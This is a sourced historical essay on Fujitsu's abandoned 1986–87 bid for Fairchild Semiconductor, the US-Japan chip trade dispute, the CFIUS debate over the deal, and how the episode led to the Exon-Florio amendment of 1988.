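# Fujitsu's Abandoned Bid for Fairchild Semiconductor (1987) and the Origin of CFIUS Screening

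## Fairchild, the chip trade dispute with Japan, and CFIUS before 1987

In October 1986 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu agreed to buy 80% of Fairchild Semiconductor, a failing chip maker in Silicon Valley. It gave up in March 1987 under political pressure, although the US government had found no legal grounds for stopping the sale. The episode matters chiefly because Congress followed it with the Exon-Florio amendment of 1988, which let the president block a foreign takeover that threatened national security. The amendment also gave real power over such takeovers to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body under the Treasury that until then could only give advice.

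### Fairchild up to 1986

Eight engineers who had left another Palo Alto firm founded Fairchild. One of them, Robert Noyce, developed the first practical integrated circuit there, a whole electronic circuit on a single piece of silicon, and by 1966 Fairchild was the largest chip maker in the world. Then its best people began to leave. Noyce and Gordon Moore started Intel, Jerry Sanders started Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), and the production expert Charles Sporck went to rescue the nearly bankrupt National Semiconductor. All three companies overtook Fairchild. *The Fairchild Deal*, a long reconstruction of the affair published by the Los Angeles Times in late 1987, reported that some by then called Fairchild "the dog of the industry", while an industry lobbyist who had once worked there still called it "the mother company of Silicon Valley".

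Fairchild had also been foreign-owned for seven years. Schlumberger, a French-controlled oilfield services company, bought it in 1979 for $397 million, according to Hart's *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (1987). Nobody in Washington opposed that sale. Schlumberger met the Pentagon's concerns about foreign ownership by setting up a New York-based subsidiary to run the company. The purchase was not unusual for its time. Hart also lists Philips of the Netherlands buying Signetics in 1975, Siemens of Germany taking a fifth of AMD in 1977, and NEC, one of Fujitsu's Japanese rivals, buying Electronic Arrays for $9 million in 1978. By 1986, then, a Japanese company had already bought an American chipmaker, but not one as large or well known as Fairchild.

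Schlumberger ran Fairchild badly. According to the Los Angeles Times, it treated Fairchild like a maker of heavy equipment. In 1983 it hired Donald Brooks from Texas Instruments to turn the business around. Brooks found a company that lagged in the leading technologies and lost money even while the rest of the industry boomed. By 1986 the oil business was in trouble too, and Schlumberger was losing patience. Brooks feared that it would break Fairchild up or close it, so he opened talks with Fujitsu.

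Brooks had few allies among other chip makers. Wilfred Corrigan, who ran Fairchild in 1977, had helped found the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the industry's lobby. Brooks, however, kept the company out of the SIA and took no part in its campaign against Japanese competition. By 1986 that campaign had been running for most of a decade.

### The chip trade dispute

The dispute centred on memory chips, especially dynamic random-access memories (DRAMs), which hold a computer's working data. One maker's DRAM can replace almost any other's, so makers compete on price and reliability. Every three years or so, a new generation with four times the capacity replaces the old one, and a firm that misses a generation can lose its sales within months.

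American firms' share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996), the fullest economic history of the dispute, is the source of these figures. (Irwin worked in 1986–87 for the White House Council of Economic Advisers, one of the agencies that doubted the industry's case.) Some figures for Japan are higher, such as Hart's figure of over 90% by 1986 for one generation of DRAM, the 256K chip. The two countries' shares of the world market for all types of chip were much closer, at about 45% each in mid-1985.

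The reasons for the Japanese firms' success were disputed. The firms were large and diversified, often backed by a bank, and between 1978 and 1985 they spent about 28% of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 16% for American firms. They kept investing through recessions in which the Americans cut back, so they had capacity ready when demand returned. Their chips were also better for a time. In 1981 Hewlett-Packard, a large American customer, reported far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. The SIA instead blamed the Japanese government, which had sponsored a joint research programme from 1976 to 1979. Hart considers that programme crucial to the Japanese advance. Irwin calls formal government support modest at best, and notes that the US government spent about ten times as much on chip research in 1986, mostly for defence.

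The market then collapsed, and the price of a 256K DRAM fell from $38 in January 1984 to $2.10 two years later. The five largest American chip makers earned $1.3 billion in 1984 and lost $343 million in 1985. Among the American firms that made DRAMs for sale to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron Technology kept making them. Counts of the lost jobs vary. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 40,000 in 1985, and Irwin gives about 55,000 in the first nine months of that year, but the Census figures Irwin reproduces show employment falling by only 19,400, from 192,300 in 1984 to 172,900 in 1986. The larger counts probably include the overseas assembly plants of American companies.

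Japanese competition explains only part of this. Irwin reports that a federal working group attributed three-quarters of the fall in American firms' 1985 revenue to weaker demand and one quarter to lost market share. Japanese firms also had losses and layoffs that year, and their share of American purchases fell. But the American industry was struggling and did not wait for demand to recover before taking legal action in 1985.

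On 14 June the SIA filed a petition complaining that Japan kept foreign chips out of its market. It filed under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. Ten days later Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping 64K DRAMs, or selling them in the United States below fair value. In September Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed a similar complaint over EPROMs, a type of chip that keeps its data when the power is off. In December the Commerce Department opened a dumping case on DRAMs of 256K and above, the first it had ever started without a company's request. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige later became the leading opponent of the Fairchild sale.

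| Product | Stage of the ruling in 1986 | Dumping margins |
|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAMs | Final, April | 11.87% to 35.34% (average 20.75%) |
| EPROMs | Preliminary, March | 21.7% to 188% |
| DRAMs of 256K and above | Preliminary, March | 19.8% to 108.72% (average 39.68%) |

Fujitsu was among the firms with a finding against it; the Los Angeles Times put its prices at 60% below fair market value. Such figures do not prove that a firm sold at a loss, though politicians read them that way. The Commerce Department compared the American price with a "constructed" value, its own estimate of the cost of production plus a profit of at least 8%. Irwin points out that in the 64K case, the one Japanese firm that supplied verifiable profit figures had earned more than 8%. The International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports have injured an American industry, found injury in that case by four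 votes to two. One dissenter observed that Japan's share of American 64K purchases had dropped from 29.3% in 1983 to 13.5% in 1985.

Japan agreed to terms shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986, when duties were about to become final. The next day President Ronald Reagan (1986) announced the agreement and the suspension of the section 301 and EPROM cases. The two governments signed the five-year agreement on 2 September. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, circulated the text as *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (1986). Japan undertook to monitor the costs and prices of chips that its firms exported to the United States and to prevent sales below each company's fair value. The monitored products included emitter-coupled logic (ECL) chips, a very fast type used in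 the supercomputers of the 1980s. Fairchild and Fujitsu both made ECL chips, and opponents of the sale later used this as a main argument against it.

The wording was loose on two other points. Japan promised only to monitor the prices of exports to third countries "as appropriate", and to "impress upon" Japanese companies the need to use opportunities to buy foreign chips. A secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), went a little further: the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" of slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and considered that this "can be realized". Washington took this as a commitment, but Tokyo did not. Foreign firms had 8.5% of the Japanese market just before the agreement and 8.6% in the second half of 1986. By late October, the week Fujitsu announced its offer,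 the SIA was already complaining that Japanese firms were still dumping chips in third countries and was asking for retaliation.

Officials had also begun to speak of the chip trade as a matter of national security. The General Accounting Office's *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* (1987), a briefing by the auditors of Congress, sets out the reasoning. Mass production of memory chips, the industry's "technology drivers", helps a country make all other chips competitively, so a country that loses memory may in a few years lose the rest, including the chips its weapons need. The auditors added that there was no agreement on what kind of industry national security required. The argument fitted Fairchild poorly, since the company had by then left the market in commodity memory chips for more specialised products. The security agencies did not unite in support of the argument.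 The Pentagon stayed neutral in the trade dispute because one faction wanted cheap Japanese components and good relations with an ally, and the National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan.

### CFIUS from 1975 to 1986

President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS, the committee that would later have to judge the Fairchild sale, on 7 May 1975 to head off new limits on foreign investment. After the oil price rises of 1973–74, the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, were putting their earnings into American stocks and bonds. Some in Congress suspected political motives and wanted restrictions. *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, quotes a Treasury memorandum stating that the committee's purpose was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions".

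Ford's executive order, the White House's *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975), named six members of CFIUS: the departments of State, Treasury, Defense and Commerce, the president's assistant for economic affairs, and the head of the Council on International Economic Policy. Each was to appoint a representative of at least assistant secretary rank, and the Treasury's representative chaired the committee. By 1986 the US Trade Representative and the Council of Economic Advisers were members alongside the four departments.

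The order gave the committee four tasks: arranging analyses of investment trends, giving guidance on advance consultations with foreign governments that planned large investments, considering proposals for new laws, and reviewing investments that "might have major implications" for the national interest. After a review, the committee could send recommendations to the National Security Council and the Economic Policy Board, but the order gave it no power to stop, delay or attach conditions to an investment. A review would not supersede any other legal process, and companies had no duty to notify the committee.

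CFIUS did little with this mandate. It met ten times between 1975 and 1980, and a critic told Congress in 1979 that it dealt with the political questions raised by foreign investment and never asked whether the investment was good for the economy. The Reagan administration had little wish to change that. In 1983 Reagan called a "free and open international investment climate" the key to recovery, and the Treasury, which chaired the committee, was among the strongest supporters of open investment. Fairchild was the only case CFIUS chose to investigate in 1986.

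### What the law allowed

A government that opposed a takeover therefore had to find the authority to stop it elsewhere. Laws restricted foreign ownership in some industries, including shipping, aviation, banking and power, but not in chip making. That left three options.

Antitrust law was the most routine. The Clayton Act forbids an acquisition that may substantially lessen competition, whatever the buyer's nationality. Since 1976 the parties to a large merger had also had to notify the government and wait while the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission examined it, and a request for more documents prolonged the wait. But to block a deal permanently, the government had to persuade a court that competition would suffer in a definable market. Fairchild and Fujitsu together did not control enough of any segment of the chip market to warrant such a case, according to the Los Angeles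 Times, although opponents of the sale later raised concerns about ECL chips.

Under the rules on classified contracts, a company needed a security clearance to do secret work for the Pentagon. The Defense Department could refuse or withdraw the clearance once a foreign owner took control, unless the company walled off the secret work under American managers or gave it up. The buyer could then lose the contracts, but the rules could not block the purchase. How much this mattered depended on how much classified work the target did. Defence contractors bought 35% to 45% of Fairchild's output, but Fairchild was not directly involved in any classified project, and no contractor depended on it as the only supplier of a technology. The 1979 arrangement with Schlumberger had also shown how a foreign owner could satisfy the Pentagon.

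The third route, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, did let the president block a transaction outright, but only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. Reagan had used it against Nicaragua in 1985 and Libya in January 1986. Using it to stop the Fairchild sale would have meant declaring an emergency because a firm from an allied country was buying one ailing company. A former official recalled that Pentagon lawyers looked for a way to stop the sale and concluded that "except in extreme cases, there was no such authority".

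All this seems to support a claim in the same newspaper account, that CFIUS "had never opposed a single foreign investment" and that the Cabinet had never discouraged a foreign takeover. A Treasury official went further and told the paper that preventing foreign investment was the one thing the country had not done in 200 years. The record in the Congressional Research Service history is less tidy. From 1980 to 1987 CFIUS investigated a number of purchases, mostly because the Defense Department asked it to, and three of them did not go through as first proposed:

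- In 1983 a Japanese firm tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel. The Pentagon then classified the metals, which went into military aircraft, and the Japanese firm withdrew.
- In 1985 another Japanese firm sought a maker of specialised ball bearings for the military. It completed the purchase after agreeing to keep production in the United States.
- In 1987 the Pentagon objected when a French firm wanted the computer division of an American multinational, because the division did classified work. The sale went ahead once the classified contracts had moved to the American parent.

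The claim is true only in a narrow sense. There is no record in these cases of a formal committee vote against a purchase, and two of the three purchases closed. But in 1983, three years before Fujitsu's offer, the government defeated a Japanese takeover without a new law or a declared emergency. The pressure came from one member of the committee using its powers as a department, which in both the steel and computer cases were powers over classified information. Fairchild had no classified projects, so the Pentagon could not use those powers against Fujitsu's bid.

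## Fujitsu's offer and its collapse, October 1986 to August 1987

### The offer and its price

Fujitsu and Schlumberger announced their agreement, formally a joint venture, on 23 October 1986. Fairchild Semiconductor's press release, *Fujitsu/Schlumberger announce intent to form new U.S. company* (1986), presented it as the founding of an American business. Fujitsu would merge its American chip subsidiary into Fairchild, make a "substantial" investment and own 80% of the new company, while Schlumberger kept 20%. A Fujitsu spokesman expected the new company to be among the world's five largest chip makers. Schlumberger had good reason to agree, since Fairchild had never made a profit under its ownership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Schlumberger to Put Fairchild in Joint Venture*, and analysts put Fairchild's losses at $165 million in 1985 and expected another $125 million in 1986.

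No cash was to change hands, and neither company gave a figure for the investment, so every published price is an outside estimate. The Los Angeles Times gave $200 million, Time $225 million, and The Christian Science Monitor's *A Japanese chill nips Silicon Valley* about $250 million. Under the announced terms, Fujitsu's money would apparently have gone into the new company, so none of these figures is a purchase price in the ordinary sense.

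### The first objections

Brooks expected trouble in Silicon Valley, so hours before the announcement he called in Andrew Procassini, the president of the SIA, and asked for an assurance that the association would not oppose the deal. Procassini agreed that it was a private matter. A week later, on 31 October, Procassini met Sporck, Noyce, Corrigan and other executives at National Semiconductor to discuss the deal again. Corrigan, who by then ran the chip maker LSI Logic, called the bid a "probe" that other Japanese companies were watching. He predicted that if it succeeded, all the large Japanese companies would be buying American chip makers by the end of 1987.

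He had some grounds for this. Chip company shares were low, and a 40% fall in the dollar had made them even cheaper in yen. Analysts quoted that day in The Christian Science Monitor named General Electric's chip business, AMD and National Semiconductor itself as possible targets. But Kenneth Flamm, a technology specialist at the Brookings Institution, thought there might be only one to three more such deals. Sporck told reporters that the sale was bad for the American industry, but the executives privately decided that the SIA would not campaign against it.

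Opposition formed faster in Washington. The day the story appeared in newspapers, Charles Ferguson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written about the industry's decline, called the Pentagon, the White House, the trade representative's office and contacts in the intelligence agencies to warn them. By the end of the month, the Pentagon, the trade representative's office and several intelligence agencies were studying the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip Maker Deal Spurs Security Review* (1986).

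Brooks flew to Washington at the end of October. At the Pentagon he met Stephen Bryen, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who questioned him about Japanese intentions and thought the purchase might be "the opening gun" of an attack on the whole industry. Michael Smith, the deputy US trade representative, and Bruce Smart, a senior aide to Baldrige, told him the sale was a bad idea. Both had negotiated the chip agreement with Japan that summer. Bryen had meanwhile told his staff to stop the sale. When government lawyers found no legal way to do it, the opponents turned to CFIUS.

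### The division in CFIUS

The committee split at its first discussions and never reached agreement. The main source for these closed meetings is a Los Angeles Times account, which is detailed enough to show each agency's position by February 1987.

| Agency | Position | Officials named |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Against the sale | Malcolm Baldrige, Bruce Smart |
| US Trade Representative | Against the sale | Michael Smith |
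| Defense | Split | Stephen Bryen and Richard Perle against the sale, Richard Armitage for it |
| Treasury | Against intervening | James Baker |
| State | Against intervening | George Shultz |
| Council of Economic Advisers, budget office, National Security Council | Against intervening | None |
| White House science office | Undecided but uneasy | None |

The Treasury and its allies relied mainly on Reagan's policy of open investment. White House economists also asked who would finance the national debt if Japanese investors felt unwelcome. Smith answered that open investment should depend on open trade, so the United States could fairly restrict Japanese investment if Japan broke trade agreements and kept its own market closed.

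Smith also tried to widen the meaning of national security. He wrote to Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, asking the National Security Council to treat the loss of technological leadership as grounds for a security review. Carlucci's staff joined the committee's meetings, as did people from the budget office, the Labor Department and the White House science office. But by February the security council and the budget office had both sided with the Treasury.

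### The arguments and the replies

The officials who briefed the press in March stressed that the sale could leave the military overly dependent on a foreign company for technology in missiles, aircraft electronics and intelligence gathering, according to Reuters' *Baldrige Opposes Japanese Purchase of Firm*. Defence contractors bought 35% to 45% of Fairchild's output, and the Pentagon feared that a Japanese owner would lose interest in the specialised chips they needed. But Fujitsu had agreed to keep that business going and to set up controls on classified information, according to Tech Monitor, a trade news service citing the Wall Street Journal.

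It is less clear whether the contractors could have gone elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times found no contractor that relied on Fairchild as its only source of a technology, but the Christian Science Monitor's *US says it will get tough with Japan on trade* stated that Fairchild made military chips that nobody else supplied. Neither newspaper named a chip, and both could be right if rivals had the technology but did not make those particular chips. In any case, the Pentagon had accepted a French-controlled owner for Fairchild in 1979. Hanson (1989), in *Regulation of Foreign Direct Investment in the United States Defense Industry*, judged that existing rules were enough to eliminate or isolate the dangers of foreign ownership in the defence industry.

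Bryen had a more specific argument about Cray Research, the Minneapolis company that led the world in supercomputers. Cray relied on Fairchild and Fujitsu for its ECL chips. A merger would have ended competition between them and left Cray buying from a company that made rival supercomputers. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's codebreaking and eavesdropping service, used Cray machines and worried that Fujitsu might withhold chips or keep the best new ones for itself. Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio warned the Justice Department that Fujitsu could dominate the American supercomputer market.

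This was the opponents' strongest point, but stopping the sale did not fully address it. Cray already depended on Fujitsu and would continue to do so. Tech Monitor reported a growing realisation in Washington that Fairchild might close if Fujitsu could not buy it, and Cray would then have lost its American source anyway. A binding promise from Fujitsu to supply Cray might have met the concern, but CFIUS had no power to demand one.

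Baldrige also claimed that Fujitsu wanted Fairchild for its distribution network, through which it could sell its own supercomputers in the United States. Bryen called this a way for Fujitsu "to launder" its nationality. The claim was weak, because Fairchild's network sold $15 chips, while a supercomputer cost about $15 million. Flamm and Brooks also pointed out that Fujitsu could already sell through Amdahl, an American computer maker in which it owned 47%. Tech Monitor thought Brooks had misunderstood the supercomputer issue, which it took to be the supply of chips to Cray. But Brooks was answering an argument that Baldrige had made to reporters only days earlier.

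Baldrige also complained of "unjust enrichment". He argued that Japanese companies had damaged the American industry by dumping and were now using their gains and a cheap dollar to buy one of its weakened members. The chip agreement strengthened this argument somewhat, because its price rules covered only imports. Flamm noted that chips a Japanese company made in the United States would be "untouchable". But dumping was a doubtful explanation for Fairchild's weakness, since the company's troubles had begun before the slump and owed much to its own management. The administration could also respond to dumping directly with duties and trade sanctions, and it was already considering sanctions.

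Bryen added that lax security in Japan had let sensitive American technology reach the Soviet Union. Senator James Exon of Nebraska, who later wrote the bill that became the Exon-Florio amendment, warned officials in letters that the American lead over the Communist bloc was shrinking. The Los Angeles Times describes no leak that involved Fujitsu, and Fairchild had no classified projects. Unclassified chip technology could still have had military uses, so the concern had some basis, but it applied to almost any Japanese purchase of an American technology company.

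Armitage, an assistant secretary of defense, countered the technology argument against the sale by saying that Fujitsu would bring Fairchild new technology that the American military could use. He was negotiating at the time for Japanese help with the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. A Pentagon consultant asked why a Japanese owner with technology to offer was worse than a French one with none. Brooks said he had written assurances that technology would flow from Fujitsu to Fairchild, but Ferguson thought this very unlikely.

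Technology would probably have moved both ways, because Japanese firms led in manufacturing and American firms in design. Fairchild also had a fast 32-bit microprocessor that Fujitsu could use. Howard Bogert, an analyst at the market research firm Dataquest, expected Fujitsu to gain more places to use its own technology, but also thought such mergers could give American companies the manufacturing skill they needed to survive.

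### Delay through the antitrust review

None of these arguments gave the government the power to stop the sale. The antitrust review kept the companies from completing it, but the review's 30-day limit ran out in mid-December. Both sides expected the Justice Department to clear the deal, so the opponents, who needed the CFIUS debate to last long enough to reach the Cabinet, raised as many antitrust objections as they could. The department sent an observer to the CFIUS meetings. When the deadline came, it demanded extensive further data that would take Fairchild and Fujitsu months to assemble, and they could not close the deal in the meantime.

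Opponents later spoke quite openly about this, though anonymously. One told the Los Angeles Times that "we did everything we could within the law to delay that process", and admitted thinking there had never been an antitrust problem. A lawyer for the companies complained that the process "was being grossly abused". A Justice Department official denied that the request was meant to cause delay or that other agencies had improperly influenced it, but acknowledged that those agencies had suggested areas to investigate.

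The admission is good evidence of what the opponents intended, because it reflected badly on them. It is weaker evidence about the Justice Department, which had at least one serious question to examine, since the merger would have made Fujitsu the world's largest supplier of ECL chips. The department never published a finding, so nobody can be sure what it would have concluded. *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2006), a history by economists at Congress's Joint Economic Committee, notes that policymakers in the 1980s worried that a president could block a threatening purchase only by declaring an emergency or by "manipulating" antitrust and other laws.

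Delay was expensive for Schlumberger because analysts expected Fairchild to lose about $95 million in 1987, or nearly $8 million a month. Schlumberger had just lost over $2 billion in a year, most of it through write-offs in its oil business, and had already classified Fairchild as a discontinued operation.

Relations with Japan also worsened as the review continued. Makoto Kuroda, a Japanese trade ministry official, said Japan was unwilling to buy American supercomputers, and American negotiators broke off talks on supercomputers and telecommunications. On 9 February 1987 the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon, sent Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger a report on the military's dependence on foreign semiconductors.

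On 19 February, the senior officials of CFIUS met at the Treasury for their most contentious session yet. Armitage and Perle, Bryen's superior, sat side by side and argued opposite positions, though both represented the Defense Department. David Mulford, the assistant Treasury secretary who chaired the meeting, saw that the committee could not agree and decided to send the report to the Cabinet's economic policy group without a recommendation.

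### Baldrige, Weinberger and the withdrawal

Without waiting for the Cabinet, Baldrige told reporters at a breakfast on 11 March that he opposed the sale and would schedule a high-level meeting on it. He complained that the Japanese had told Americans to expect no supercomputer business in Japan while Fujitsu was "over here trying to buy Fairchild". Officials had told Reuters that he had asked the White House to consider blocking the purchase on national security grounds.

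Weinberger's view is less clear. In February nobody in CFIUS knew how he would settle the division in his department, and in March Reuters could not establish his position. On 13 March the Los Angeles Times, citing Pentagon officials, reported that he had joined Baldrige in fighting the sale. Time's *Keep the Fox From the Coop* also reported that both secretaries were asking the White House to consider blocking it. After the bid collapsed, Brooks said he understood Weinberger to be neutral.

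Neither side's evidence is strong. The newspaper's Pentagon sources were anonymous, and one faction in the department had strong reason to claim the secretary's support. Brooks was an interested party repeating what he had heard. Weinberger had previously opposed transfers of advanced technology abroad, so the reports are plausible, and he was probably leaning against the sale by mid-March. But Baldrige was the only Cabinet member whose opposition was public and undisputed.

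On Monday 16 March Schlumberger announced that it and Fujitsu had called off the deal. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled*, it blamed "rising political controversy" that made it unlikely the sale could close "within a reasonable time". W. T. McCormick, a company spokesman, said that the government had no legal way to oppose the sale and that the reasons were political. In a letter in the annual report, Schlumberger (1987), the chairman instead wrote that getting the "necessary Government approvals" would have taken many more months. The two explanations are compatible, because the companies needed the antitrust review to end and nothing obliged the Justice Department to end it soon.

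The companies gave up the sale before any agency had issued an order or reached a decision and before the Cabinet had ruled, so later accounts that call it "blocked", as many do, are inexact. The government never had to show that the purchase was dangerous. The companies withdrew because they faced an open-ended wait, a public campaign by a Cabinet secretary and the prospect of trouble afterwards. Officials could have restricted the merged company's government contract work so heavily that the deal would have been, in the newspaper's words, "burdensome at best and unworkable at worst".

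### The sale to National Semiconductor

Brooks was furious and blamed his competitors, above all Noyce and Corrigan. In a memo to all employees on 13 April, he called competitors "the primary force behind the failure of the merger" and accused them of telling customers that Fairchild had no future. Brooks overstated their role. They had lobbied against the deal, but the SIA had stayed out of it, and the officials who did most to stop the sale had their own reasons.

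Within days of the withdrawal, Tech Monitor reported, he had also proposed that Fairchild's managers buy the company, with close ties to Fujitsu in research, manufacturing and sales. At first he did not expect Fujitsu to put up money, but by the summer it was backing the buyout. Fujitsu pulled out in August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Backing for Buyout Group Reportedly Withdrawn*. The trade paper Electronic News, cited by Tech Monitor, blamed political sniping in Washington. The managers carried on with support from Citicorp, an American bank, while Schlumberger set a deadline of 30 September to settle Fairchild's future.

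National Semiconductor made the best offer. The Los Angeles Times reported that it agreed to pay about $122 million in shares and warrants, which could give Schlumberger around 8% of National if fully converted, and that the companies completed the sale in October. The paper called this a "fire sale price", about half of what Fujitsu had offered. That comparison is rough, because Fujitsu's figure was an estimate for 80% of a larger joint venture, and National's price excluded some unused factories and their debt. A better comparison is with the $200 million at which analysts valued Fairchild in August, of which National paid about 60%.

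National was the clearest winner. It had annual chip sales of about $1 billion, and Fairchild added about $500 million. Fairchild was strong in fast bipolar chips, which complemented National's strength in low-power CMOS chips. Tech Monitor found a "substantial body of opinion" that the price was a bargain. Sporck had spoken against the Fujitsu deal from the start, and National had hosted the meeting of 31 October. There is no evidence that he was planning to buy Fairchild then, although the later purchase makes his opposition look self-interested. Analysts at the time thought National was in enough financial trouble to be a takeover target itself.

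The gain to national security is harder to identify. Cray kept two competing sources of ECL chips, and Fairchild's chip business had an American owner for the first time since 1979. Schlumberger took a $220 million loss on the sale and kept other parts of the company it had bought in 1979, including the aerospace and defence business. A French-controlled company therefore kept an American defence business after Washington had driven a Japanese buyer away from the chip business. Fujitsu had been reconsidering a $130 million chip plant in Gresham, Oregon, because of the merger, but announced that it would build it.

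## How the failed bid led to the Exon-Florio amendment, 1987 to 1990

### The gap in the president's powers

Fujitsu's withdrawal in March 1987 did not change the law. If another foreign buyer had refused to withdraw, the president would still have had to declare an emergency under IEEPA to block the purchase on security grounds. At a Senate hearing that June, Senator Pete Wilson of California called such a step "virtually the equivalent of a declaration of hostilities" against the buyer's government.

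Karim (1995), in *Foreign Acquisitions of U.S. Companies*, a National Defense University paper, argued that declaring an emergency against a Japanese buyer, when nobody had protested against the French-controlled one, might have started a trade war that harmed American security more than the sale would have.

According to Karim, officials had also explored a milder option, an agreement under which Fujitsu would keep Fairchild making military components for some years and invest a minimum amount in its plants and research. If Fujitsu broke the agreement, the government could only have counted that against it when awarding contracts. Fujitsu abandoned the bid before the two sides had agreed on terms. The president had no power stronger than such a request but short of declaring an emergency, and Senator Exon set out to create one.

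### Exon's first bill and the hearing of June 1987

Exon's bill covered much more than that gap. James Florio, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced a similar bill in the House, and Congress took up the proposal as part of a large trade bill. The Institute for International Economics' *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006), the fullest legislative history, shows how much of the first version Congress later dropped.

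| | Exon's first bill, 1987 | Law as passed, 1988 | Main opponents of the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The Commerce secretary, at the request of any department or agency head | The president or the president's designee | The Reagan administration |
| Grounds for blocking | National security or "essential commerce" | National security | Baldrige, Baker, other officials and business leaders |
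| Factors to weigh | Defence needs, the economic welfare of individual industries, unemployment, lost government revenue, lost skills or investment | Defence needs and the industrial capacity to meet them | Baldrige |
| Deals covered | Mergers, acquisitions, takeovers, joint ventures, licensing | Mergers, acquisitions, takeovers | Senator Bob Kasten, a pro-trade business group |

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing on 10 June 1987, published as *Acquisitions by Foreign Companies* (1987). The most vocal critic of Exon's proposal was Malcolm Baldrige, who had publicly campaigned against the Fujitsu sale three months earlier. He told Exon that the senator was "trying to kill a gnat with a blunderbuss". He said that the economic welfare of individual industries "could mean anything to anybody" and that the phrase would frighten investors. He also asked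 how anyone could know that job losses after a takeover would not make an industry more competitive and increase employment later. He accepted that the president should be able to block a purchase on national security grounds, though the Institute for International Economics counts him as the one speaker who saw no need for greater authority.

Baldrige's two positions are hard to reconcile. In March he had made economic complaints about dumping and "unjust enrichment", but in June he argued that economic grounds had no place in the law. As a Cabinet member, he had to defend the administration's policy of open investment. He may also have wanted to oppose this one purchase without a statute that invited complaints about every foreign purchase. A desire for more departmental power does not explain his testimony, because the bill would have put his own department in charge.

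Exon and Senator John Breaux of Louisiana replied that the powers were discretionary. Breaux told Baldrige that the bill would not require him to carry out a single investigation. But the Institute read the bill as requiring the Commerce secretary to investigate whenever another department head asked, and as leaving only the decision to block discretionary.

Other senior officials objected to "essential commerce" too. Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, wrote that reviewing the economic effects of foreign investment contradicted the administration's belief in markets. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the term "broad and ambiguous" and feared it would lead to an approval process for almost any foreign investment. The most damaging objection came from James Baker, the Treasury secretary, who wrote to the committee that he would find it "particularly difficult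 to recommend that the President sign the bill" if the provision survived. Richard Darman, who had recently stepped down as Baker's deputy, told the senators that officials use this wording when they want to recommend a veto but cannot commit the administration to one.

Exon and his supporters then agreed to narrow the text by dropping joint ventures and licensing, which Kasten and the business group had defended as ordinary ways for American companies to work abroad or with foreign partners. Fujitsu and Schlumberger had called their deal a joint venture, but the final law would probably have covered it because Fujitsu was to take 80% of an existing business.

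On 19 June the committee limited the other disputed phrase to "essential commerce which affects national security". The administration still objected, and Reagan threatened to veto the whole trade bill over it. The bill went back to the conference committee, where members of the House and Senate settle a common text. The version Congress enacted mentioned neither essential commerce nor economic welfare.

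### The veto of May 1988

Reagan vetoed the first trade bill on 24 May 1988, and sources differ on whether Exon's clause was one of the reasons. The Congressional Research Service states that the administration vetoed the bill partly because of the words "national security and essential commerce". The full text of Reagan's message to the House (Reagan Library, 1988) does not support this, since it mentions neither foreign takeovers nor essential commerce. Reagan objected mainly to a rule requiring companies to give workers advance notice of plant closings and layoffs. He also objected to limits on Alaskan oil, a Council on Competitiveness, a new institution to arrange debt forgiveness, ethanol imports and a change to the Trading with the Enemy Act.

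The only line that might cover the clause is a general complaint that parts of the bill "push us in the direction of protectionism", and news reports make even that reading unlikely. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Offers to Sign Trade Bill Without Labor 'Frills'* reported that, before the veto, an administration strategist described the plant-closing rule as the primary objection. The paper's *Trade Bill Vetoed; House Overrides* reported that, after the veto, the White House spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, said Reagan would "probably" sign a bill without that rule or the Alaskan oil provision.

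The phrase was probably already gone by then, because the conference committee finishes its work before a bill reaches the president. The Congressional Research Service seems to have conflated the veto threat, which changed Exon's clause, with the veto itself, which Reagan issued for other reasons.

Within four hours, the House voted 308 to 113 to override the president's veto. The Senate vote on 8 June was 61 to 37, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 100th Congress > Senate > Vote 589*, five votes short of the two-thirds majority needed. Congress then passed a second trade bill, which included the Exon-Florio amendment and became law on 23 August 1988.

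### How far Fairchild caused the law

Many accounts trace the Exon-Florio amendment to Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild. The New York Sun's *Provision in the Heart of Port Case Was Designed for Japanese Threat* says the bid "stirred Congress to act". Florio told the paper of a fear that the American military would one day depend on "the good will of Japanese computer chip people". He was recalling events from many years earlier, but Karim makes the same connection and cites statements that Florio and Exon made in Congress in April 1988.

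Sir James Goldsmith, a British corporate raider, had also alarmed Congress by trying to take over Goodyear Tire and Rubber. The Institute for International Economics names his bid and Fujitsu's as the two that caused a stir. The Goodyear bid may help explain why Exon's first bill covered unemployment, lost government revenue and the welfare of individual industries. These are natural worries when a raider targets a large tyre maker, but they have little to do with chips for supercomputers. After Congress cut those parts, the remaining law fitted the Fairchild case much better than the Goodyear one.

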